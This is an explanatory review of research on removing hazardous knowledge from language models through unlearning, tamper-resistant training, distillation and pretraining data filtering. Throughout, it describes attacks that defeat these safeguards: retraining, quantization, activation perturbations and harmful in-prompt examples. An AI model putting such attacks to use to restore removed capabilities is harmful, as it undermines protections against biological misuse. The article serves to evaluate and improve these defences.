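At full precision, the model in the third row looks as if it had never trained on the novels. Rounding its weights to 4 bits brings back most of the text, while the control barely changes. The effect varies between methods, since the model in the last row ended only slightly above the control. More sophisticated ways of rounding gave similar results on a collection of news articles.

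One remedy is to make larger changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and, to limit the damage, updated only the parts of the network most involved in producing the forget text. After 4-bit quantization, the score in the third row was 16.4 instead of 75.6. The damage to the model's general abilities was still sometimes severe. With one method, its score on a general trivia test fell from 6.7 to 0. The results also depended heavily on the settings.

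Quantization is also a convenient test for outsiders because it needs no examples of the removed material. The framework in *Open-MMUnlearning* includes it as a stress test. A user who quantizes a model to fit on a laptop can restore the removed knowledge by accident.

### Hidden more often than erased

These experiments used different models and attacks, so an objection to one often doesn't apply to another. For example, retraining might teach a model new facts, but rounding its weights can't. Zhang and colleagues' models had learned the forgotten text in fine-tuning, while Deeb and Roger's main results concern facts from pretraining. The best explanation for all these results is that the tested methods mostly made knowledge inaccessible and left much of it in the weights. The planted birthdays are the clearest exception, since two methods seem to have erased most of them.

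The results do not rule out successful unlearning, and newer methods are designed to pass these tests. Layered unlearning, for example, is meant to prevent retraining on some facts from restoring the others. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a combination of three newer techniques left Llama 3.1 8B with 30.9% accuracy on Years after retraining on T, compared with 64.3% for RMU. The combination lowered the model's MMLU score by only about a point.

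## Unlearning designed to withstand retraining

Ordinary unlearning methods train a model until it does badly on the forget set, without accounting for how it would behave if someone retrained it. Several groups have since designed methods with retraining in mind. The one with the best evidence so far overwrites much of the original model and then trains it again, which takes not much less compute than a new pretraining run.

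### Same answers, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked what would happen if unlearning succeeded perfectly on the surface. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and treated Korean as the capability to remove. They also trained a never-exposed control on the English text alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the control on text in both languages. At each position, the program compared the probabilities that the two models gave to every possible next token *t*:

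D = sum over *t* of P_control(*t*) × log(P_control(*t*) / P_imitator(*t*))

This quantity is zero only when the two models agree exactly. Training brought it close to zero, so no unlearning method that works on outputs could realistically do better.

The researchers then retrained both models on Korean for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and judging each model by the rate that recovered the most Korean. Even the control learned some Korean, but the bilingual model regained the language much faster, although the two had started with almost identical outputs. A third model, which began with random weights and was trained to imitate the control, was about as slow as the control. The difference must therefore lie in the weights that the bilingual model kept from its first training. The result was the same for a model with 300 million weights that was meant to keep addition and subtraction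 but lose multiplication and division.

This experiment explains why a low score on the forget set is such weak evidence of how well the removal withstands retraining. It also leaves a designer with two broad options: changing how the old weights respond to training or discarding them.

### Simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to change how a model's weights respond to retraining. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or circuit breaking, which also acts on a model's activations. TAR fine-tunes a copy of this model on hazardous text for several steps, as an attacker would, then calculates which weight changes would make the attacked copy worse at the hazardous subject. It averages these changes over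 several simulated attacks, applies them to the original model, and repeats the process with fresh copies.

A second term protects the model's other abilities by keeping its predictions on ordinary text accurate and its activations close to their earlier values. Together, the two terms give the objective, where *θ* stands for the weights:

minimise λ₁ × average over attacks of L_resist(attack(*θ*)) + λ₂ × L_retain(*θ*)

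Calculating exactly how a change in *θ* affects the outcome of an attack would mean tracing its effect through every step of the simulated fine-tuning, which may not be feasible. TAR uses a shortcut and treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.3, and the attacked copy would do worse on hazardous text if that weight were 0.1 lower. TAR then lowers the original weight from 2.0 to 1.9, on the assumption that the next attack will again add about 0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

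The choice of L_resist mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious option of maximising the attacker's prediction error, but the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success training the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens, which eventually made the simulated attacks fail from start to finish.

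Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on the WMDP subjects with up to 26 attacks, many of which they had not used in training. They varied the learning rate, optimizer, batch size and data, and added attacks that had broken earlier versions of the method. They report that the safeguard withstands hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, and they assume an attacker with a limited budget, for example 500 steps.

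That is a more serious effort than most unlearning studies make. But the main results give the average over all the attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a model scored 65% before treatment, 25 attacks leave it guessing at 25%, and the last one restores the full 65%. The average is:

(25 × 25 + 65) / 26 ≈ 26.5%

By that figure the safeguard looks almost perfect, but anyone who finds the last attack can recover the whole capability. This invented example is close to what Lee and colleagues describe: in the original evaluation, TAR resisted most attacks, but a few recovered performance completely. They also couldn't find settings, in the time they spent, under which TAR preserved enough of their own models' general ability to be worth comparing.

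Other defences have the same weakness. RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of the forgotten material, did well against some of the attacks that Lee and colleagues tried. It did much worse when they shrank and slightly perturbed all the weights before retraining the model. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites tests by Che and colleagues as evidence that no proposed defence, including TAR, had consistently withstood relearning. An attacker can choose an attack after the developer has decided which ones to simulate and released the model, so the worst result over a wide search is much more useful to the developer than the average.

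### Unlearning in overlapping stages

Deeb and Roger found that retraining a model on some forgotten facts brings back the others. Qian and colleagues suspected that this happens because ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism that suppresses all the facts, so an attacker who disables it for a few facts disables it for all. They designed Layered Unlearning to create several such mechanisms that an attacker would have to disable separately.

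The developer splits the forget set at random into parts, say A, B and C. In the first stage, the model unlearns A while training to keep B and C. In the second, it unlearns A and B while keeping C, and in the third it unlearns everything. Throughout, it also trains on a retain set R of general material. With *k* parts F₁ to F_k, and any existing unlearning method *U*, stage *i* is:

θᵢ = *U*(θᵢ₋₁, forget F₁ to Fᵢ, retain R and Fᵢ₊₁ to F_k)

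The first stage can succeed only if the model suppresses A without suppressing B or C. If an attacker then retrains the finished model on B, this should disable whatever suppresses B, including anything that suppresses A and B together or all three parts. C then comes back too. But the mechanism from the first stage suppresses only A, so A should stay suppressed.

A small model showed this effect on a toy task, classifying points on a plane. After ordinary unlearning, retraining on B restored accuracy on A to 93%. With layering, it restored accuracy on A to only 30%. However, the protection worked in only one direction, since retraining on A still restored accuracy on B to 96%.

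Qian and colleagues then applied the method to Zephyr-7B, using RMU for each stage. They retrained the model either on multiple-choice questions, as Deeb and Roger had done, or on raw text covering the same material. The table shows percent accuracy on the WMDP questions, with averages calculated from the other rows.

| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, questions | Layered RMU, raw text |
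|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 41 | 45 | 40 | 49 |
| A | C | 45 | 49 | 50 | 54 |
| B | A | 41 | 48 | 31 | 44 |
| B | C | 46 | 48 | 50 | 54 |
| C | A | 43 | 50 | 26 | 36 |
| C | B | 39 | 44 | 34 | 42 |
| Average | | 42.5 | 47.3 | 38.5 | 46.5 |

The one-way barrier is clear when an attacker who holds only C retrains the model on questions, because accuracy on A reaches only 26%, close to guessing. Retraining on raw text is the stronger attack and raised that score to 36%. On average, layering lowered the recovered accuracy by 4 points against questions and by less than 1 point against text. Other researchers had already used both kinds of retraining, but Qian and colleagues knew of no thorough comparison between them. They point out that the advantage of raw text became visible only because layering had made the model more resistant to retraining on questions.

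Here too, the averages make the method look stronger than it is. The best attack reached 50% against plain RMU and 54% against the layered version. Someone who retrains on the first part faces no barrier, and because the split is random, a textbook on the subject would probably contain facts from every part.

Layering worked better with SimNPO, a simplified relative of NPO. On the same test, it lowered average recovered accuracy from about 51% to 42%, whether the attacker used questions or text, and lowered the best attack's result from 55% to 47%. The model still scored well above guessing after these attacks.

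These results may also overstate how much protection layering gives, because Qian and colleagues used one fixed set of training settings for their attacks. They note that these settings were enough to break the ordinary versions of RMU and SimNPO, but other settings might work better against the layered versions. More parts might add protection, but the number of pairs that the model must tell apart grows as *k*(*k* − 1)/2, from 3 with three parts to 45 with ten. The number of combinations on which an attacker could retrain grows faster, as 2^*k* − 2, from 6 to 1,022. The researchers also did not test retraining on unrelated text, which was enough to undo RMU in Doshi and Stickland's experiments.

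### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Lee and colleagues took the other option and discarded the old weights. In their first experiment, the imitator that began with random weights had been as slow to learn Korean as the control. A developer with a real model has no such control to imitate, but does have unlearning methods that produce roughly the right outputs. The researchers therefore unlearned Korean from the bilingual model, then trained a new model from random weights to reproduce the unlearned model's next-token probabilities. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

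The procedure works because unlearning hides a capability from the unlearned model's outputs, and the new model learns only from those outputs. If the unlearned model responds to Korean text with probabilities that carry no information about Korean, the new model cannot learn the language from them, even if the old weights still contain knowledge of it.

Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads text it is meant to forget. Distillation made all three much more resistant to retraining, and in some cases the new model relearned nearly as slowly as the never-exposed control. The quality of the unlearned model limited how resistant the distilled model could be. On arithmetic, MaxEnt left 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left 62%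 on the first pair and 6.8% on the second, and the model distilled from it was less resistant than the one distilled from MaxEnt.

This procedure requires about as much training as building the model in the first place. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, reduces the cost by damaging the old weights instead of replacing them. After unlearning, the program changes every weight as follows:

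θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

Here *N* is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new model, α sets how much of the old weight to discard and β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the model starts again from random weights. In most of their comparisons, Lee and colleagues used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. A weight of 0.50 that meets a noise value of 0.20 then becomes:

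0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212

At these settings the formula mostly shrinks the weights and adds little noise. That fits the researchers' finding that α matters far more than β, and that shrinking alone can work. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the retained subject or has gone through the pretraining text once.

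To measure the benefit, Lee and colleagues placed each model on a scale between ordinary unlearning and perfect filtering, where P is performance on the forgotten subject after retraining:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

A score of 0 means the damage and repair added nothing, and a score of 1 means the model relearns no more than one trained from scratch without the forget data. Robustness rose roughly in proportion to α for Korean, but for arithmetic it improved little until α reached 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60–80% of the compute, and only 0.01% of the pretraining data had to be labeled as inside or outside the forget set. By contrast, RepNoise and SAM, a method that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights, deteriorated badly over 500 steps of retraining.

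The reduction in labeling is more impressive than the reduction in compute. A developer who filters a corpus has to classify all of it, and mistakes leave some of the subject in the training data. With UNDO, the developer labels only enough text for ordinary unlearning and can use the rest for distillation without labeling it. The reduction in compute is less certain because Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the unlearned model unless its outputs have been stored. A forward pass usually takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so 60–80% of the steps would take roughly 80–107% of the computation.

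These are the strongest results described so far for removal after pretraining, because they compare the treated model directly with one that never saw the data. But the tasks are artificial. Half of the language model's training text was Korean, which is about as easy to separate from English as any subject could be. Hazardous biology makes up a tiny part of a real corpus and shares its vocabulary and much of its content with ordinary biology.

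The evidence on WMDP is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model Google trained on 2 trillion tokens, and attacked the resulting models in seven ways with various learning rates. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to retraining, but it also lowered MMLU scores by nearly five points, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability.

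They attribute this to too little repair. Without Google's training corpus or much compute, they distilled on 300 million tokens, about 0.015% of the original amount, which was too little for the model to recover from heavy damage. Its MMLU score fell from 55% to 49% when they shrank the weights by 25%, to 37% when they shrank them by 35%, and to 25%, the level of guessing, when they shrank them by 60%. In the artificial tasks, repairing that much damage took 20–35% of the pretraining text. The same share for Gemma 2 2B would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times what they used.

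Their explanation is plausible, and a large developer could test it. Until one does, the evidence that UNDO works comes only from models with at most 300 million weights. The case for using it is strongest when a developer already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, as many do to make a model cheaper to run, because unlearning the subject first would then add little cost.

### Blocking knowledge the model never had

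Unlearning is meant to remove what a model already knows, so even perfect removal would not stop an attacker from teaching a released model something new. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, tried to make a model slow to learn a chosen subject, whether or not it already knew anything about it.

They illustrate the idea with a tiny network whose output on the forbidden subject is *w* × *u*, where *u* is an internal activation and *w* the weight applied to it. Setting *w* to zero makes the output zero for any *u*, so two models with different activations look identical. An attacker now trains the model toward an output of 1. With learning rate η, the first step raises *w* from 0 to η × *u*, and the output becomes:

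*w* × *u* = η × *u*²

The output rises by η if *u* is 1, but by only 0.01η if *u* is 0.1. Lee and colleagues found in practice that models with the same outputs can learn at different speeds, and this arithmetic shows one way that can happen.

The method, Gradient-Sealed Unlearning (GSU), looks for similar slow points in real models. The layers of Llama and Qwen models contain many gates. Each computes a number *u* from its input and passes it through a fixed curve, φ(*u*) = *u* / (1 + e^(−*u*)). Training multiplies the signal that updates a gate's weights by the slope of this curve. The slope is 0.5 at *u* = 0, about −0.05 at *u* = −4 and about −0.001 at *u* = −9. A gate's weights therefore hardly change when *u* is far below zero.

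To find the gates that matter, GSU briefly fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject and notes which gates rise. It discards the copy, returns to the original weights and trains the model to push the selected gates below a threshold τ:

L_seal = average of max(*u* − τ, 0)²

With τ = −4, a gate at −1 adds 9 to the average and a gate at −5 adds nothing. The full objective also includes an ordinary unlearning term and a term that protects general ability.

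For knowledge that the models had never learned, Li, Wang and colleagues used the invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. They fine-tuned six models on questions about 180 of the authors and made the other 20 the forbidden subject. The defender and the attacker each had a different set of ten questions about each of the 20. The attacker trained on its questions for ten passes, and the researchers measured how much of each answer the model could complete, counting correct tokens back from the end. For example, a ten-token answer whose last three tokens are right scores 30%.

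The table gives this score after five passes and the highest score at any point where the model still had 90% of its original general ability.

| Model | After five passes, no defence | After five passes, GSU | Highest usable score, no defence | Highest usable score, GSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 50.1 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.4 | 19.9 | 50.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 53.7 | 86.2 |
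| Qwen3.5 2B | 6.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 66.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 98.5 | 98.4 |

Li, Wang and colleagues stress that GSU usually beats other unlearning methods on these measures. Compared with no defence, however, the benefit is small for most models and absent for the largest Qwen. The second measure can also mislead. After five passes, the 3B Llama with GSU had learned as much as the undefended one. Its highest usable score is low apparently because the attack damaged its general ability, so the later scores didn't count. In the 8B Llama, GSU seems to have done the opposite and left the attacker with a better model.

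Measurements inside Qwen3.5 2B help explain the modest gains. GSU lowered the average slope at the selected gates from 0.40 to 0.31, but it rose back to 0.37 during the attack, reversing about 70% of the reduction. Even before the attack, only about 3% of the readings at these gates were below the threshold of −4. In a separate experiment, the researchers blocked all learning through the most sensitive 10% of gates in each layer, and the model still learned about three quarters as much as before, evidently by other routes.

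The attacks were also mild. They ran for 130 updates on TOFU's invented authors and 150 on WMDP, with one random seed. On TOFU, the researchers chose one learning rate for each undefended model and reused it against every defence, whereas Lee and colleagues searched ten rates for the most damaging one. Every attack used ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. The attacker's questions concerned the same 20 authors as the defender's, so the tests do not show whether GSU would protect a subject that the defender had sampled badly.

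The WMDP results do not show that GSU is sturdier than plain RMU, because the attack was too weak to break either. After 125 updates on hazardous biology text, the undefended Zephyr-7B scored 65.4%, the GSU version 34.1% and the RMU version 34.8%. Łucki and colleagues had already shown that RMU can be broken, restoring almost the full score of an RMU version of Zephyr with just five texts.

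## Filtering biology text out of pretraining: the Deep Ignorance models

A developer can avoid the need for unlearning by filtering a dangerous subject out of the pretraining corpus. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. The researchers came from EleutherAI, an organisation that builds and studies open models, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered the pretraining runs, which helps explain why few groups outside commercial laboratories do such experiments.

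All the models had the same design and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, in a phase called annealing, contained a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions. One model trained on the whole corpus, while the others trained on versions with most of the text about biological threats removed. The filtered models are therefore close to a control that most unlearning studies lack, which is a model never trained on that text.

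### A word list and a classifier

The first of the filter's two stages flags any document that contains two or more terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, such as "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics". This requires only a text search, so it takes little compute even for a corpus of about 410 million documents. To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract terms from papers in the WMDP biology forget set and assess whether each was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection of hazardous and general biology papers.

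On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The second stage checks the flagged documents with a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. The classifier reads each document in chunks and rejects the whole document if it gives any chunk more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold this low because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping dangerous text.

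"Deep Ignorance" compares two main versions of the filter. The strong filter uses only the list and removes everything it flags. The weak filter does the same for the web pages but adds the classifier in the annealing phase.

| Filter | Web pages removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (list only) | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak (list, with classifier in annealing) | 8.42% | 4.96% |

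To keep the number of training tokens equal, the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once.

Much of the removed text was harmless. The weak filter rejected papers on virology and public health, along with a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring, and a programmer's question about disguising code. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how often the filter was wrong on the training corpus itself, because that would have required labelling a great many documents.

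The most expensive version, which used the classifier in both phases, added less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model:

(2.62 × 10²⁰) / (3.14 × 10²²) ≈ 0.83%

About two thirds of that extra computation went into using large language models to write and label examples for the classifier. A developer could reuse the classifier for later models. Lee and colleagues' UNDO needed most of the compute of a new pretraining run to match a filtered model. But filtering can't repair an existing model, so a developer who discovers after training that the filter let too much through has to use unlearning or pretrain the model again.

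### Answers that give themselves away

The WMDP biology questions are an obvious test for the filtered models, but their answer options contain clues. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also found that three large language models scored between 50% and 55% when given the options without the questions. A model can therefore do well on WMDP while knowing little about biological threats.

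O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected sets. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three language models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868.

The second set hides the options from the model. A program places each of the four answers after the question in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it:

score(answer) = log P(answer | question) / length of answer

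The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by length avoids favouring short answers, since every extra word makes an answer less probable. The model processes each answer separately, so it can't compare the four and pick the longest. Questions that depend on the list of options, such as those with an "all of the above" answer, do not work in this format. Removing 197 such questions left 1,076.

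The table gives accuracy in percent before any attack.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 questions with giveaway options | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The 868 other questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| Questions with the options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. They lost little or nothing on MMLU, and the weakly filtered model's average over four general tests was slightly higher than the unfiltered model's. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's account of the project, the researchers say they were surprised that filtering out so much harmless text did so little damage.

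The multiple-choice result is less clean. On the 868 questions, the weakly filtered model kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing:

(33.9 − 25) / (43.2 − 25) = 8.9 / 18.2 ≈ 49%

Some of that margin may still come from clues in the options. O'Brien and colleagues dropped a question only if all three language models had guessed it, so questions that one or two of them guessed are still in the set. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.67% of the original 1,273 questions right without reading them. Its score on the remaining 868 can be worked out from that:

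(0.5467 × 1,273 − 405) / 868 ≈ 33.5%

So a model that wasn't shown the questions would have done about as well as the filtered models. Llama 3.3 is ten times their size and probably better at guessing, so the filtered models' scores may also reflect some knowledge of the biology. The test with hidden options better measures what the filter removed.

The filtered models might also have scored badly because filtering left fewer multiple-choice biology questions in their training data. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 100,000 multiple-choice exercises, from which they had removed hazardous biology. Both models' scores rose by about two points, and the gap between them hardly changed.

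### Circuit breaking as the comparison

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which an earlier benchmark had found to be the unlearning method most resistant to retraining. Like RMU, circuit breaking disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, but it pushes each one to be perpendicular to what it was before instead of toward a shared target. If the original activation is (3, 4), then (8, −6) would do, because:

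3 × 8 + 4 × (−6) = 0

A second part of the training objective keeps activations on harmless text the same. The method trains small sets of added weights, called adapters, at six of the model's 32 layers and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Deep Ignorance also tests a version with latent adversarial training. Each training step searches for a small disturbance to the model's activations that would make it give the unwanted answer, then trains the model to withhold that answer despite the disturbance. This is meant to suppress knowledge that ordinary questions don't bring out. Deep Ignorance leaves out Tamirisa and colleagues' TAR, which it describes as too computationally demanding and delicate.

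Before any retraining, neither filtering nor circuit breaking was clearly better. The models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower (the goal here) on multiple-choice questions, while the filtered models scored slightly lower when the answer options were hidden. Circuit breaking was more resistant when the prompt included 16 solved questions, and filtering was more resistant on average to GCG's strings of odd tokens. These results alone would give a developer who keeps the weights private little reason to filter a corpus, since circuit breaking can be added to a finished model.

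### Retraining on the missing papers

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set for two epochs, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs updated all the weights and two trained only adapters. The published curves average the four runs.

Retraining reversed the order of the two methods. The circuit-broken models soon scored as high as the unfiltered model again, while the filtered models improved but stayed noticeably below it to the end. O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores during the attack but don't list the final values, and the headline figures of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens measure the attack's length, not how much the models learned. EleutherAI counts a model as tamper-resistant if its WMDP score stays below the baseline after the attack, so a filtered model could regain most of the difference and still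 meet that standard.

In a University of Oxford press release about the study, Casper went further, saying that a filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This seems inconsistent with the rise in the filtered models' scores. EleutherAI more cautiously claims resistance but not robustness, because it does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. It hopes that resistance will be enough against attackers with little data.

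The two approaches differed more sharply under benign relearning. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on WikiText, it rapidly undid circuit breaking, much as ordinary web text had undone RMU in Doshi and Stickland's experiments. The filtered models' scores did not improve. Circuit breaking had evidently left the knowledge in the weights, whereas the filtered models had little to recover, so any gains the filtered models made from the biology papers were probably new learning.

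This difference is the study's best evidence for filtering, and it doesn't depend on how the attack on the filtered models was tuned. The evidence that the filtered models resist retraining on biology is weaker, because all the published runs used the same learning rate and an average can hide the most successful run. In a later experiment, O'Brien and colleagues found that raising the learning rate gradually at the start made the attack slightly more effective, so their main attack was probably not the strongest they could have run.

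The number of steps also exaggerates how much longer this attack was than earlier ones. It ran for 10,000 steps, 20 times as many as the 500 used by Tamirisa and colleagues, but each of their steps used up to 128 examples rather than 16. This attack therefore processed 160,000 examples, 2.5 times the maximum of 64,000 in theirs.

### How hard the attack would be to extend

Running the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 305 million tokens is not a large amount and that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands more. In processor time, the attack cost about 0.2% as much as pretraining one of the models:

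(17 × 2) / 15,632 ≈ 0.2%

*Deep Ignorance* predicts that data will be the harder constraint for an attacker. It cites the cost of developing WMDP and argues that collecting truly hazardous material would require even more expertise. That cost is a rough guide because it covers writing and checking the questions as well as gathering the papers, which came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. An attacker who needs only such papers would spend much less than one who needs unpublished laboratory knowledge.

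For the ICLR conference version of their paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) added a test in which the attacker trains on documents the filter had removed. They compared training on the 80,000 annealing documents that the classifier had rated most hazardous with training on the WMDP papers, using 150 million tokens of each. The papers raised scores more than the filtered documents did, especially when the answer options were hidden. This suggests that the main attack used unusually effective training material. But O'Brien and colleagues expect the difference to shrink if an attacker has everything the filter removed, since the test used only the highest-rated documents.

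The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is slightly larger, scores 72%. A better model might learn more from the same papers, but the study can't show how much more because all its models are the same size.

### When the prompt contains the answer

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models can use hazardous facts supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial for one who had it.

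The filtered models scored close to guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with them. EleutherAI suggests that a small gap remains because the best answers draw on background knowledge as well as the text in the prompt. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore use hazardous information that it had never learned.

Circuit breaking is more useful than filtering when the prompt supplies hazardous information, because it responds to hazardous content in the activations, wherever that content came from. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking tended not to answer correctly even when the abstract was in the prompt. The combination also held up better than filtering alone when the prompt contained solved examples.

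But the combination, like every other defence tested, failed when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. This is probably because retraining removes the circuit breaking and the abstract supplies the facts that filtering kept out. Someone who downloads the weights can do both. If a developer keeps the weights private, the model's ability to use supplied text can even be an advantage. The developer could give trusted scientists a model connected to a database of sensitive papers, and give everyone else the same model without the database.

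In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down the danger of models using search tools because people could use those tools without a model. By autumn 2026, O'Brien had changed his mind, writing in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026) that he had reasoned too much from the chatbots of 2025. He can program, yet still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an attacker who already has the relevant papers may still gain a lot from a model that can work with them.

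O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient for open-weight models and worries that his paper painted "a too rosy picture" of it. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but not as models become more capable. He changed his mind because he revised his view of how much a model helps someone who can already find the information. His experiments hadn't changed, and the paper had already reported filtering's failures.

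### Disturbing the activations

O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the models without changing their weights. They searched for disturbances to the activations at five layers that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same disturbances to the test questions. The attack worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, and circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted it better. The attack failed against the filtered models when the answer options were hidden.

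If the disturbances had brought out hidden knowledge of biology, scores should have risen in both formats. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbances instead made the models better at using general patterns in multiple-choice questions. This fits with a strong model's ability to answer a third of the 868 questions without reading them. It remains a guess, because they did not check which patterns the models used, and because a weak trace of knowledge might also help a model recognise an answer that it would not otherwise rate as probable.

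### Teaching false biology

A model that has learned false versions of the facts might be even harder to retrain than one that lacks them. Researchers at Anthropic had reported some success in changing a model's beliefs with invented documents. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the forget set in two ways and added the results to the annealing phase of strongly filtered models. One version replaced names and numbers with wrong ones that a non-expert would not notice. The other kept the subject of each paper but replaced its content with garbled school biology about the parts of a cell.

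The false documents seemed to slow the attack slightly when O'Brien and colleagues measured it with multiple-choice questions. They gave no improvement on the other tests, and they often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the rewritten papers, though false, made the models familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit clues in the questions. They also suspect that the false claims never formed a consistent picture because Claude rewrote each document separately, so two papers might give the same virus different false properties. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this way of producing false documents than against training on false documents in general.

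### Why facts are easier to filter than behaviour

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of these models. The table shows how far the models complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

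| Attack | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning adapters | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The filtered model appeared to work perfectly when it wasn't under attack. After fine-tuning, it complied about as much as the unfiltered model, and when the prompt contained examples, it complied more than the unfiltered model.

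O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, their term for tendencies to behave in a certain way. A specific fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them usually can't work it out, so a few examples would not enable it to answer a thousand questions about virology. Toxic language needs no such facts, because a model that has learned ordinary English has most of the words it needs to write an insult and can pick up the style from a few examples.

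Maini and colleagues proposed that models need some exposure to harmful text to recognise and refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to propensities but not to precise knowledge. Their explanation is plausible but has not been tested directly. The toxicity models were about a quarter the size of the biology models and, unlike the biology models, had been trained to follow instructions. A cleaner experiment would filter facts from the training data of one copy of a model and toxic text from that of another, then attack both in the same way.

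The distinction may also weaken as models improve. A commenter on O'Brien's posts objected that a capable model could reconstruct a hazardous method from general science, even if it had never seen the method described. Filtering would then have to remove the general science too, along with much of what makes the model useful. WMDP mostly tests knowledge of particular facts, so a low score does not answer this objection. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Unfiltered* model page describes a public collection of 18 models from the project, which other researchers can use to try stronger attacks. Testing whether reasoning can replace the missing facts would require filtered models considerably more capable than these.

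## Removing medical knowledge during pretraining

Pretraining experiments on hazardous biology are expensive, and small models know too little about the subject for a test to detect its removal. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore used medicine as a harmless substitute. Medical text is plentiful, small models learn some of it, and biology is close enough to medicine that a loss of biology knowledge would show that a method removes too much. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used the same subject and most of the same setup to test whether training a model against medical text makes it harder to retrain on medicine than filtering alone does.

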